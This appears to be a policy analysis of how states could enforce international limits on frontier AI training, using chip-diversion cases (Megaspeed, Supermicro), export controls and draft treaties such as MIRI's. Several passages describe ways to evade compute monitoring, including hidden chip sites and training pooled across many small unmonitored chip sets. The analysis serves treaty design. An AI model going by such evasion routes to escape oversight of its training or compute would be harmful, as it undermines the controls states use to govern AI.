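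Extradition has a stricter condition, because most treaties allow it only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that Canada had no matching crime, since it no longer had similar sanctions on Iran. In 2020 a Canadian judge rejected this because the essence of the accusation was fraud, which is also a crime in Canada. Meng stayed on bail in Vancouver until September 2021, when American prosecutors settled with her and dropped the request. Without a matching law on training, prosecutors seeking to extradite the developer's managers would also need evidence of deception that they could charge as fraud.

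Prosecutors cannot reach suspects who stay in their home country, but many travel abroad. In a price-fixing case unrelated to AI, the US Department of Justice is waiting for France to extradite an executive arrested there.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law, such as suspending a treaty, but that a state may take to make another state stop a breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first demand compliance, its response must be proportionate, and it may not use force. An unlicensed training run by a private company is not automatically a breach by the country where it takes place. If that country never joined the treaty, it has not breached it, and other states can take only steps that were lawful anyway, such as cancelling aid or refusing to sell it chips. The Commission also left open whether states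 that have suffered no particular injury may take countermeasures, so an AI treaty would need to settle that.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese users. It reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. At $40,000 each, that is about 120,000 chips, four-fifths of the number in the example run. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government has announced charges against it.

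| | United States | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation began | 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Law it can apply | Export controls | Fraud and false declarations | Export permits and false customs declarations |
| Evidence within reach | Records of American suppliers | Declarations made in Singapore | Import records and the chips still there |
| People it can arrest | Those in the US | Those in Singapore | Those in Malaysia |
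| Position in early December 2026 | Criminal investigation open; company blacklisted | Company and six people under investigation | Customs checking for re-exports |

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes the American side. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. If the reported purchases did continue until February 2026, they must have come through other suppliers. Also in June 2025, American agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with the local police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, which they could do only because Singapore agreed.

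Singapore's home affairs ministry says it first learned of American interest in the company from the inspection, four months into its own investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, the police took Huang's passport that day and kept it for eight months. The companies under investigation had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police suspected that they had lied about the final destination. To prove it, the police needed records from both the supplier and the destination. The minister, K Shanmugam, had said of a similar case, "We have no visibility beyond our borders" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

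Singapore repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help getting information from Supermicro, the American server maker, and says it received little. Supermicro replied that it had answered every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a warning for playing down her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. They are still investigating whether Megaspeed's declarations were false, but the other six suspects have not been in Singapore since the investigation started.

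Malaysia has the best access to the chips but the fewest laws to apply to them. Its permit requirement for re-exporting American AI chips began in July 2025. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* cites trade records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology in the year to June 2025. Any of those chips that left Malaysia before July did not need the permit, although lying to customs about them would still have been an offence. Officials have also contradicted one another. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister said his ministry had not opened an investigation, while the home minister later said the police had been investigating possible diversion through Malaysia since April 2025.

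Malaysia and Singapore both say they do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expect companies to take account of them. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* quotes Malaysia's statement, and Singapore's is almost identical. Neither government can therefore arrest anyone for the offence the United States is investigating.

The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six linked companies on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. Officials will presume refusal of any application for a licence to supply them, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that had lent Speedmatrix money secured on Speedmatrix's entire business. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake.

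Chris McGuire, a former American official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's purchases, because it did not include a special foreign direct product rule and most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. That seems right, so the gap mainly concerns less powerful chips. The listing still came late, since Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed, and Speedmatrix's installed chips will keep working unless the data centres that host them cut Speedmatrix off.

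The delay was partly a choice by the United States. It had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held back planned listings of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, it suspended for a year a rule that extended listings to the subsidiaries of listed companies. It listed Megaspeed only after a scandal over Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive led senators and the treasury secretary to criticise the Commerce Department. A state may have full legal power over a supplier at home and still not use it while negotiating over something else.

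### The Supermicro servers

The American and Taiwanese prosecutions over Supermicro servers concern separate schemes. American prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. That scheme allegedly began in October 2023, more than two years earlier.

Much of the evidence was in the United States or had come to American officials directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors had the manufacturer's sales records, the false statements made to a Commerce Department inspector, and security camera footage of people moving serial number stickers with a hair dryer. They could arrest Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, who has not pleaded guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, and UA.News' *Super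 Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027. The third man, a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, is a fugitive. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so if he is there, the United States would depend on Taiwan to prosecute him. Supermicro is not a defendant.

Taiwan's case was much faster. Its coast guard came across the servers during a drug-smuggling investigation, and prosecutors in Keelung made their first searches on 20 May 2026 and issued indictments 96 days later. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the defendants allegedly bought 130 servers with false papers saying they would stay in Taiwan. Of these, 74 reached Chinese buyers through places such as Indonesia and Japan, and customs stopped the other 56.

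Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports charges against eight defendants, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, a Supermicro salesman and a manager at the data centre where the servers were supposed to go. A ninth defendant faces separate charges of taking money from a distributor.

Taiwan had not yet adopted the American controls, so the charges are breach of trust and forgery, with a maximum of five years in prison. According to United Daily News, Nvidia and Supermicro had sent people to check the data centre in September 2025. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager knew that the buyer was passing off a price quotation as a lease, and that the rented space was too small for 130 servers. Customs demanded a Taiwanese strategic-goods export permit for the last 56 servers, and the forged application exposed the scheme.

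The Nvidia manager denies the charges and told the court in October that many of the decisions were not his alone. Nvidia says it found no sign that he knew of the diversion. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the company also raised the case with Taiwanese politicians, who replied that they had no role in it. The court held a second preparatory hearing in November. The head of the company that bought the servers is still at large.

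At the usual eight chips per server, the 74 servers that got through held 592 chips, equal to about 2,000 H100s, or a little over 1% of the example run. Taiwan moved quickly because the forged papers, the last servers and most of the suspects were there. In the Megaspeed case, the suspects, the supplier's records and the servers were in at least three countries.

In Singapore, as in Taiwan, prosecutors can bring charges for false declarations but not for the diversion itself. Singapore has charged five people and six companies in a related case over servers sent to Malaysia, mostly for false declarations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. This suggests that a treaty on training could usefully include a modest clause requiring every host country to make operators declare their large customers. A false declaration would then be an ordinary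 crime in that country, and local prosecutors could act on it even if their government had little interest in AI.

### When two states order opposite things

A company may be unable to obey one state without breaking the law of another. Some states create this conflict deliberately through blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with particular foreign laws. The EU adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. It bars EU companies from complying with the American laws it lists. The Commission can permit compliance if the company or the EU would otherwise suffer serious damage.

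The leading case is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2021. Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of an Iranian state bank. When American sanctions on the bank returned in November 2018, Telekom cancelled the contracts without giving a reason. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its turnover in the United States.

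The court held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply. A company may normally cancel a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests that it cancelled to comply with the listed sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a national court may restore the contract, provided the effect on the company is not disproportionate. To judge that, the national court has to consider how much the company could lose and whether it had asked the Commission for permission to comply.

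The judgment gives Iranian customers a real argument in court but did not change companies' incentives much. Breaking the blocking statute in Germany carries a fine of at most €500,000, while American sanctions threatened half of Deutsche Telekom's business. The statute also does not list the American export regulations, so a data centre operator in Frankfurt can obey the chip rules without breaching the statute.

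China's laws are broader. Since January 2021 its commerce ministry has been able to order companies not to comply with a foreign law it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. In May 2025, after BIS warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning might be breaking that law.

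A Malaysian operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer may lose its supply of chips if it keeps the developer as a customer without an American licence. If it cuts the developer off, the developer can sue it in China. The operator's choice will probably depend on where it has more to lose, and an operator with no assets in China has little to fear from a Chinese judgment.

American courts rarely excuse a company from a court order because foreign law forbids it to comply. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day on three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation into North Korean sanctions. The banks said that Chinese law required prosecutors to request the records from the Chinese government instead. The court rejected this argument, partly because earlier requests to the Chinese government had rarely produced complete records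 on time.

A treaty could prevent much of this conflict by requiring parties not to apply blocking laws to steps the treaty authorises, and by protecting companies from lawsuits for complying. However, it could not bind a host state that had not joined.

### Getting an unwilling host to cooperate

In 2022 China changed its position on two kinds of American inspection, once when its companies' supply of American goods was under threat and once when their access to American markets was. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long complained that China's commerce ministry delayed its visits to companies that bought American goods. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the company on a warning list, and that after another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List. The ministry began arranging the visits, and in December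 BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the warning list. Russia, which was already under very broad export controls, did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

The United States has used access to its stock market to press China to allow audit inspections. For more than a decade, China had refused to let American regulators inspect the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would delist those companies if the refusal continued. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and by December the American regulator reported that it had complete access in Hong Kong to the records it had chosen.

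Both threats worked because China wanted to keep something the United States could take away, and because the concessions were fairly small. Allowing visits to warehouses and access to auditors' files is a much smaller concession than allowing inspection of a frontier training run. The threats against Russia failed because it had little left to lose.

A state can also put pressure on the company instead of its government. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) blacklisted an Indian firm partly because its evasive behaviour had prevented inspections. Such measures can severely harm a company with no other supplier. In April 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from US suppliers for breaking an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, replace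 its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS.

### How far chip controls have slowed Chinese training

ZTE had no substitute for American chips in 2018. The controls on AI chips have been in place since October 2022, which has given Chinese developers time to look for substitutes. Researchers disagree about the result.

People who think the controls failed usually cite DeepSeek. The company reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the 40% utilisation assumed for the example run, that is about 4×10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the example run. The model was still competitive with the best American ones on many tests. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*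 (2025) that controls cost American firms sales and push China to build its own chip industry. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that American suppliers affected by export controls had lost $130 billion in market value.

In a report a month earlier, Gregory Allen, also at CSIS, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek, blaming gaps in the rules and late enforcement. The H800, for example, was legal to sell to China until October 2023. Allen also reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million chip dies from TSMC through intermediaries. Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, said that controls take years to show their effect because developers keep using the chips they already have. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

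Epoch AI's figures partly support each side. It estimated in January 2025 that the training compute of leading Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, against fivefold elsewhere. Over three years, that produces a gap of more than four times. But the slower growth began about a year before the export controls, so they cannot be the whole cause. Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, a small lag given the gap in computing power. Chinese developers made up for much of that gap with better methods, and probably by learning from the outputs of American models.

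The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The controls seem to have limited China's computing power much more than the quality of its best models. If China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, it has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's cautious figure, enough for eight example runs at once. Restricting supply to this extent would not have prevented a single prohibited run, though it would have reduced how many developers could attempt one. Nobody knows what tighter controls would have achieved, because the real ones had large gaps from the start.

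Market pressure depends on the developer wanting to sell, but it should last longer than supply pressure because it does not give developers a reason to build their own chip industry. The EU has used it to get answers from foreign companies, but is not known to have stopped a training run. Supply pressure therefore looks better for keeping the number of possible sites small, and market pressure for getting information from developers that already have the chips.

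### If C refuses to act

On day 50, C says the run is legal under its law and refuses to send anyone to the site. Half of the 5×10^26 FLOP remains, and at the present pace the run will finish in another 50 days.

A has the quickest remedy. The developer's engineers direct the run remotely from A, so A can order them to stop and arrest managers who refuse. It can also freeze the developer's bank accounts and seize any copy of the weights in A. C's refusal does not affect any of this, unless the developer has enough staff in C to continue the run without the engineers in A.

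If A is reluctant, B can order the operator to close the developer's account, but C can forbid the operator to comply, and C's police can take over the building. B can then refuse to supply spare chips, but this would achieve almost nothing in time, because at a failure rate of 0.45% a year C's site would lose about 60 of its 100,000 chips in 50 days. Threatening to withhold the next generation of chips is more serious, but it will work only if C or the operator values those chips more than this run.

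D might cooperate even though C does not. If D shuts down its 46,000 chips on day 50, C's chips need about 73 days instead of 50 to finish the remaining 2.5×10^26 FLOP alone. D's cooperation would therefore delay the model by only about three weeks.

E can immediately announce that it will not allow the model on its market, and ask other large markets to do the same. The developer may give up the training run if it expects to lose enough customers. If the developer wants the model only for its own research, the only market access E can withhold is for the developer's other products.

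Criminal cases would come too late to stop the training run. Taiwan needed 96 days from its first searches to its indictments, even with most of the suspects and evidence in one place, and the United States took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed. Prosecution can still deter later developers whose managers expect to travel or keep money abroad.

If both A and C protect the run, the other states probably cannot stop it by any of these means unless the operator obeys B. They can make the run more expensive by cutting off chips, closing markets and sanctioning the banks and suppliers that deal with the developer. If C had joined the treaty and promised to prevent unlicensed runs, the other states could also suspend obligations they owe to C, such as a commitment to supply it with chips. Some proposals for AI treaties also provide for the use of force.

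## What draft AI agreements choose, clause by clause

Researchers have drafted treaties that address many of these questions, including the use of force. The most detailed is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out fifteen articles with notes on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. The parties would halt progress towards "superintelligence", possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead, and other states would join them.

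The MIRI draft uses several anchors at once.

| Article | Main rule | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| I | No party develops superintelligence or allows it "within their borders and jurisdictions" | Place, plus whatever else "jurisdiction" covers |
| IV | Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | Activity, for entities within a party's jurisdiction |
| V | Sets of chips above 16 H100-equivalents go into declared facilities | Chip and place |
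| VI | Tracking of new chips; presumed refusal of sales to non-parties | Chip |
| VII | Constant checks on what declared chips are doing | Chip and place |
| VIII | Limits on research that makes training more efficient or harder to detect | Activity |
| XII | Sanctions, sabotage or force against anyone building superintelligence | None; the claimed basis is self-defence |

Companies appear only as entities within some party's jurisdiction, and no article restricts the sale of an ordinary finished model.

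### How the limits support each other

Under Article IV, each party bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.

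By itself, this would be as hard to check as any other activity rule. Article V helps by limiting how much computing power anyone can have outside a monitored building. Scher and colleagues calculate what 16 H100s can do, assuming that the chips work in an 8-bit number format, which doubles their peak speed, and reach half of that peak:

- 16 × 1,979×10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58×10^16 operations per second
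- 10^22 ÷ 1.58×10^16 ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or two years

On the slower assumptions used for the example run, someone with 16 undeclared chips would pass the approval level in 18 days but need five years to reach the level at which training is banned. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on the declared sites.

The chip limit is less effective at enforcing the 10^23 FLOP limit on existing models. A small group could download an open model and reach that limit in 73 days with the same 16 chips, without owning more than the draft allows. Scher and colleagues accept that the chip limit might have to fall to 8 H100s, which would double the time.

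Owners of small sets of chips could also combine them. A hundred owners with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if training over the internet did not slow them down. This would break the rules, because Article II counts chips that work on a task together as one cluster, but it might go unnoticed. Article VIII therefore bans research into training methods that would work across scattered, unmonitored sites.

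Article VIII, the draft's most controversial clause, also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in a little over four years, which 16 H100s can perform in a week. Without the research limits, the chip limit would stop supporting the training ban after about four years.

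Article VI covers new chips. Inspectors would follow them from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. This looks feasible because few companies can make such chips.

Finding hidden chips that already exist is much harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement methods in eight proposals, including two by MIRI researchers. They judged that outsiders could still find most sites of about 10,000 H100s if nobody hid them. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. They could not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

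A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days at the example run's speed per chip. Scher and colleagues admit that a 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce. They would rely on sales records, interviews, police stings and whistleblowers, and would register the largest sites first. Their suggested timetable reaches the 16-chip sets only in the second year, although Article V gives parties 120 days. They also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so there would already be many chips to find there.

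### What "within its jurisdiction" leaves open

Articles I, IV and V all depend on the word "jurisdiction", but it is not among the twenty terms that Article II defines. On a narrow reading, it means a party's territory and little else, which is roughly how the European Court of Human Rights read similar words in its own convention in the *Banković* case of 2001. On a broad reading, it covers everyone a state may lawfully regulate, including its nationals abroad.

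Suppose the developer in A sets up a subsidiary in a state outside the treaty, and the subsidiary trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. On the narrow reading, A has no duty to stop the training. Even on the broad reading, A may have no such duty, because the subsidiary would normally be a national of the other state. A's duty is clear only if people in A direct the training.

An engineer from A who takes a job with a foreign company in a non-party state raises a similar problem. A can ignore the engineer's work on the narrow reading but may have to forbid it on the broad one, although Article IV refers to "any entity", which may not include an individual. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the MIRI draft has no clause on nationals abroad. A footnote suggests that states could treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, an offence that many states will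 prosecute wherever it happened.

Article VIII deals better with work spread over several countries. It forbids parties to fund, host, supervise or supply banned research, among other kinds of help. Scher and colleagues had in mind a company in one state that hires someone in a second state to operate chips in a third, which is very close to the example run. But the list covers research, not training runs. A matching list in Article IV would be an easy improvement, and the drafters could add a sentence making each party responsible for companies based in its territory and the subsidiaries those companies control.

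### The example run if C has joined

Suppose all five states have joined. The example run uses 500 times the training compute that Article IV allows. Using the chips in both C and D, it would pass 10^22 FLOP in three minutes and 10^24 in less than five hours. Weekly reports from the operator would come too late to be useful at these thresholds, which is why the draft requires advance approval and continuous on-site checks.

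Splitting the run doesn't help the developer either. C's site alone would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and D's in about fifteen. The developer would need 500 sites to keep each one below 10^24 FLOP, and more than 9,000 to keep each one within the chip limit. A low threshold thus avoids most of the problems that a higher one has with runs split across several states.

C has to declare its 100,000 chips and accept monitoring. The operator keeps the chips and can still rent them out to run existing models, but cannot move any of them without 14 days' notice and approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the system. The agency can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but the developer's general model would not qualify.

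If C allowed the run anyway, the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, could demand closer monitoring, make C give up hardware or call for sanctions. C could also withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to destroy its large clusters or hand them over, a condition that a state determined to leave might not honour. The NPT has no comparable condition and requires only three months' notice.

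### The example run if C stays outside

Suppose that A, B, D and E have joined and C has not. MIRI's *Summary* explains that Article I does not require parties to enforce the ban against outsiders. They need only assist, or at least not impede, others' reasonable efforts to do so.

D shuts down its 46,000 chips. C's chips alone could finish the run in 146 days, so D's compliance delays the developer by about six and a half weeks. A must order the managers and engineers on its territory to stop, which ends the run unless the developer can continue without them.

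B's duties are less clear. The operator is a B company, but Article IV covers whoever "conducts" a training run, and the operator only rents out the chips. B does have to stop supplying C. The draft presumes that exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties will be refused, and even ordinary chips made on 28-nanometre or newer processes would need authorisation. These include the chips in phones and many cars, so staying out would seriously disadvantage C. The 100,000 chips already in C would keep working.

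The draft does not stop developers in C from renting chips in the states that have joined. Scher and colleagues consider this tolerable because inspectors would monitor those chips, though they say a ban on remote access could be added. The American rule of November 2026 is stricter, but only towards companies from certain countries.

If the developer were a C company with its staff in C, no party would have authority over any part of the run. The parties could still restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. After those steps, Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on the data centre. One party could act alone on credible evidence, but it would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and end the operation once the threat had gone.

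The developer's purpose would hardly matter. Under Article II, the parties assume that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. A company in C that used 1.1×10^24 FLOP to train a translation model could therefore become a target.

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, so C would not have broken the agreement. The parties agree among themselves not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but C would be free to do so. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. States that accept self-defence before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent, and a training run is far from an imminent attack. Force authorised by the Security Council would have a much stronger legal basis. With the United States and China leading the agreement, two of the five states with a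 veto there would already support it.

### How other drafts differ

A draft treaty from 2023 proposed a global cap on training compute, also at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. It covers finished models as well as training. Each party would have to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of any system above the cap, whether civilian or military. In the example, E would have to stop people on its territory from using the model even if C had allowed the training. This would have outlawed many models already in use. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their draft would let people keep using them.

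The 2023 draft does not limit chips. Governments would report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate later about an agency to check the reports, so the draft's cap on training would be much harder to verify. The draft also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, though developers mostly train with shorter ones. The MIRI draft counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, which leaves less room for dispute over how to count operations.

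Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in three further proposals from 2025: *Building the Pause Button*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on chips or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute cap treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | None set | None set |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 operations per second |
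| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 operations per second |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |

At 5×10^26 FLOP, the example run is below the thresholds for the training bans in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, so it could go ahead with a licence if only the total mattered. Both drafts also limit computing speed, which could block the run. If these limits apply to a site's peak speed in the usual 16-bit format, C's and D's sites each exceed the limit in *A Narrow Path*. The limit in *Keep the Future Human* matches the threshold for large clusters in the 2023 American order, so the two sites exceed it only if their speeds are added together.

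*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is more flexible. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's management and information security. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. For the example run, the treaty would have to specify which institute orders the pause. An institute in C could rely on the local police to enforce the order at the site, while one in A could order the developer to stop everywhere.

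Martin and Kelly (2026), two law professors, argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. These constraints apply to an activity, so they need support from another anchor, as Article IV of the MIRI draft needs Article V. If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, a treaty's main task is to assure each government that the other is complying, and punishment matters less.

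### Three objections to the MIRI draft

The United States and China would have far more power than any other party. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each can veto the agency's decisions. Amendments take effect for every party as soon as the council agrees. A French university would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a model with 5×10^22 FLOP in Lyon. Surprise inspections also need the council's consensus, so either power could block one on its own territory, a veto that no single state has under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

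Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without these two countries, which would dominate it in any case, and that a small council can react quickly when the technology changes. The council could admit other members. Besides any inspections, each of the two would watch the other with its own intelligence agencies. These points are a good argument for requiring both to agree on the limits, but they don't explain why France should accept amendments its parliament has never approved. Letting each of the two veto inspections on its own territory also weakens the draft where trust is lowest.

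The second objection is to the use of force. Scher and colleagues answer that states will act against a grave threat whatever a treaty provides, so a clear text deters better and can include safeguards against abuse. They cite the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges by the Stuxnet computer worm and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They acknowledge that precedents show only that something is feasible, not that it will work. These two also don't show that using force is lawful, since many governments and lawyers condemned the strikes. One safeguard is that the council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but if a finding of abuse needs consensus, the United States or China could block one against itself.

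Critics can also object that the training limit is below the compute used to train models people already use. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues put at about 3×10^24 FLOP, was already at three times the limit when they wrote. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which size of run will produce dangerous abilities, so the limit should leave a margin for better algorithms. Arms treaties have often set limits below existing stocks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

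The argument for a margin is reasonable if one accepts Scher and colleagues' view of the danger. A harder problem is that the draft limits training far more than the use of trained models. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to developing superintelligence. Developers now rely on their best models for their own AI research, which makes that judgement doubtful. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could automate much of AI development, a treaty would also have to control how people run them, with more invasive checks.

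### What governments have signed or said

The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has little to do with training. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the UK and the EU were among the first to sign. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law against harm from AI systems. Its duties apply directly to public authorities and companies acting for them, while each party chooses how to deal with other private companies. It exempts national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. It has no compute threshold, so the example run would be outside it at least until the developer released the model.

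The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 does cover training, but it binds nobody. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

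- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

The accord applies to companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its reference to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", which has no geographic limit. If the developer in the example had signed, its promise would cover the chips in C and D as well as its offices in A. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The accord also sets no maximum size for a training run. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility that governments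 may later turn the steps into law.

The US government has been cool towards international limits. At the UN Security Council in September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. After a summit the same month, the United States and China agreed on a channel to communicate about AI incidents and planned a dialogue for November. The channel resembles an early step in MIRI's plan for building up to a treaty, in which the two countries set up secure communications and notify each other of large training runs before negotiating any limits.

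China has supported international institutions more openly, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The UK hosted the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, promised to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. In 2025 the UK and the United States declined to sign the declaration from the follow-up summit in Paris. Twenty other countries and the EU have since called for keeping AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight body, but neither the United States nor China signed. None of these proposals and declarations proposes a limit on training or identifies what a limit would attach to.

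In *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, Robert Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. Trager, who helped to design the plan for certifying states, now proposes an international standards body modelled on those in finance. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would start with countries that have no frontier developer. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU's members and others make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. They do specify an anchor, the market, and their plan needs no consent from C. They want these countries to agree on a joint programme before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.
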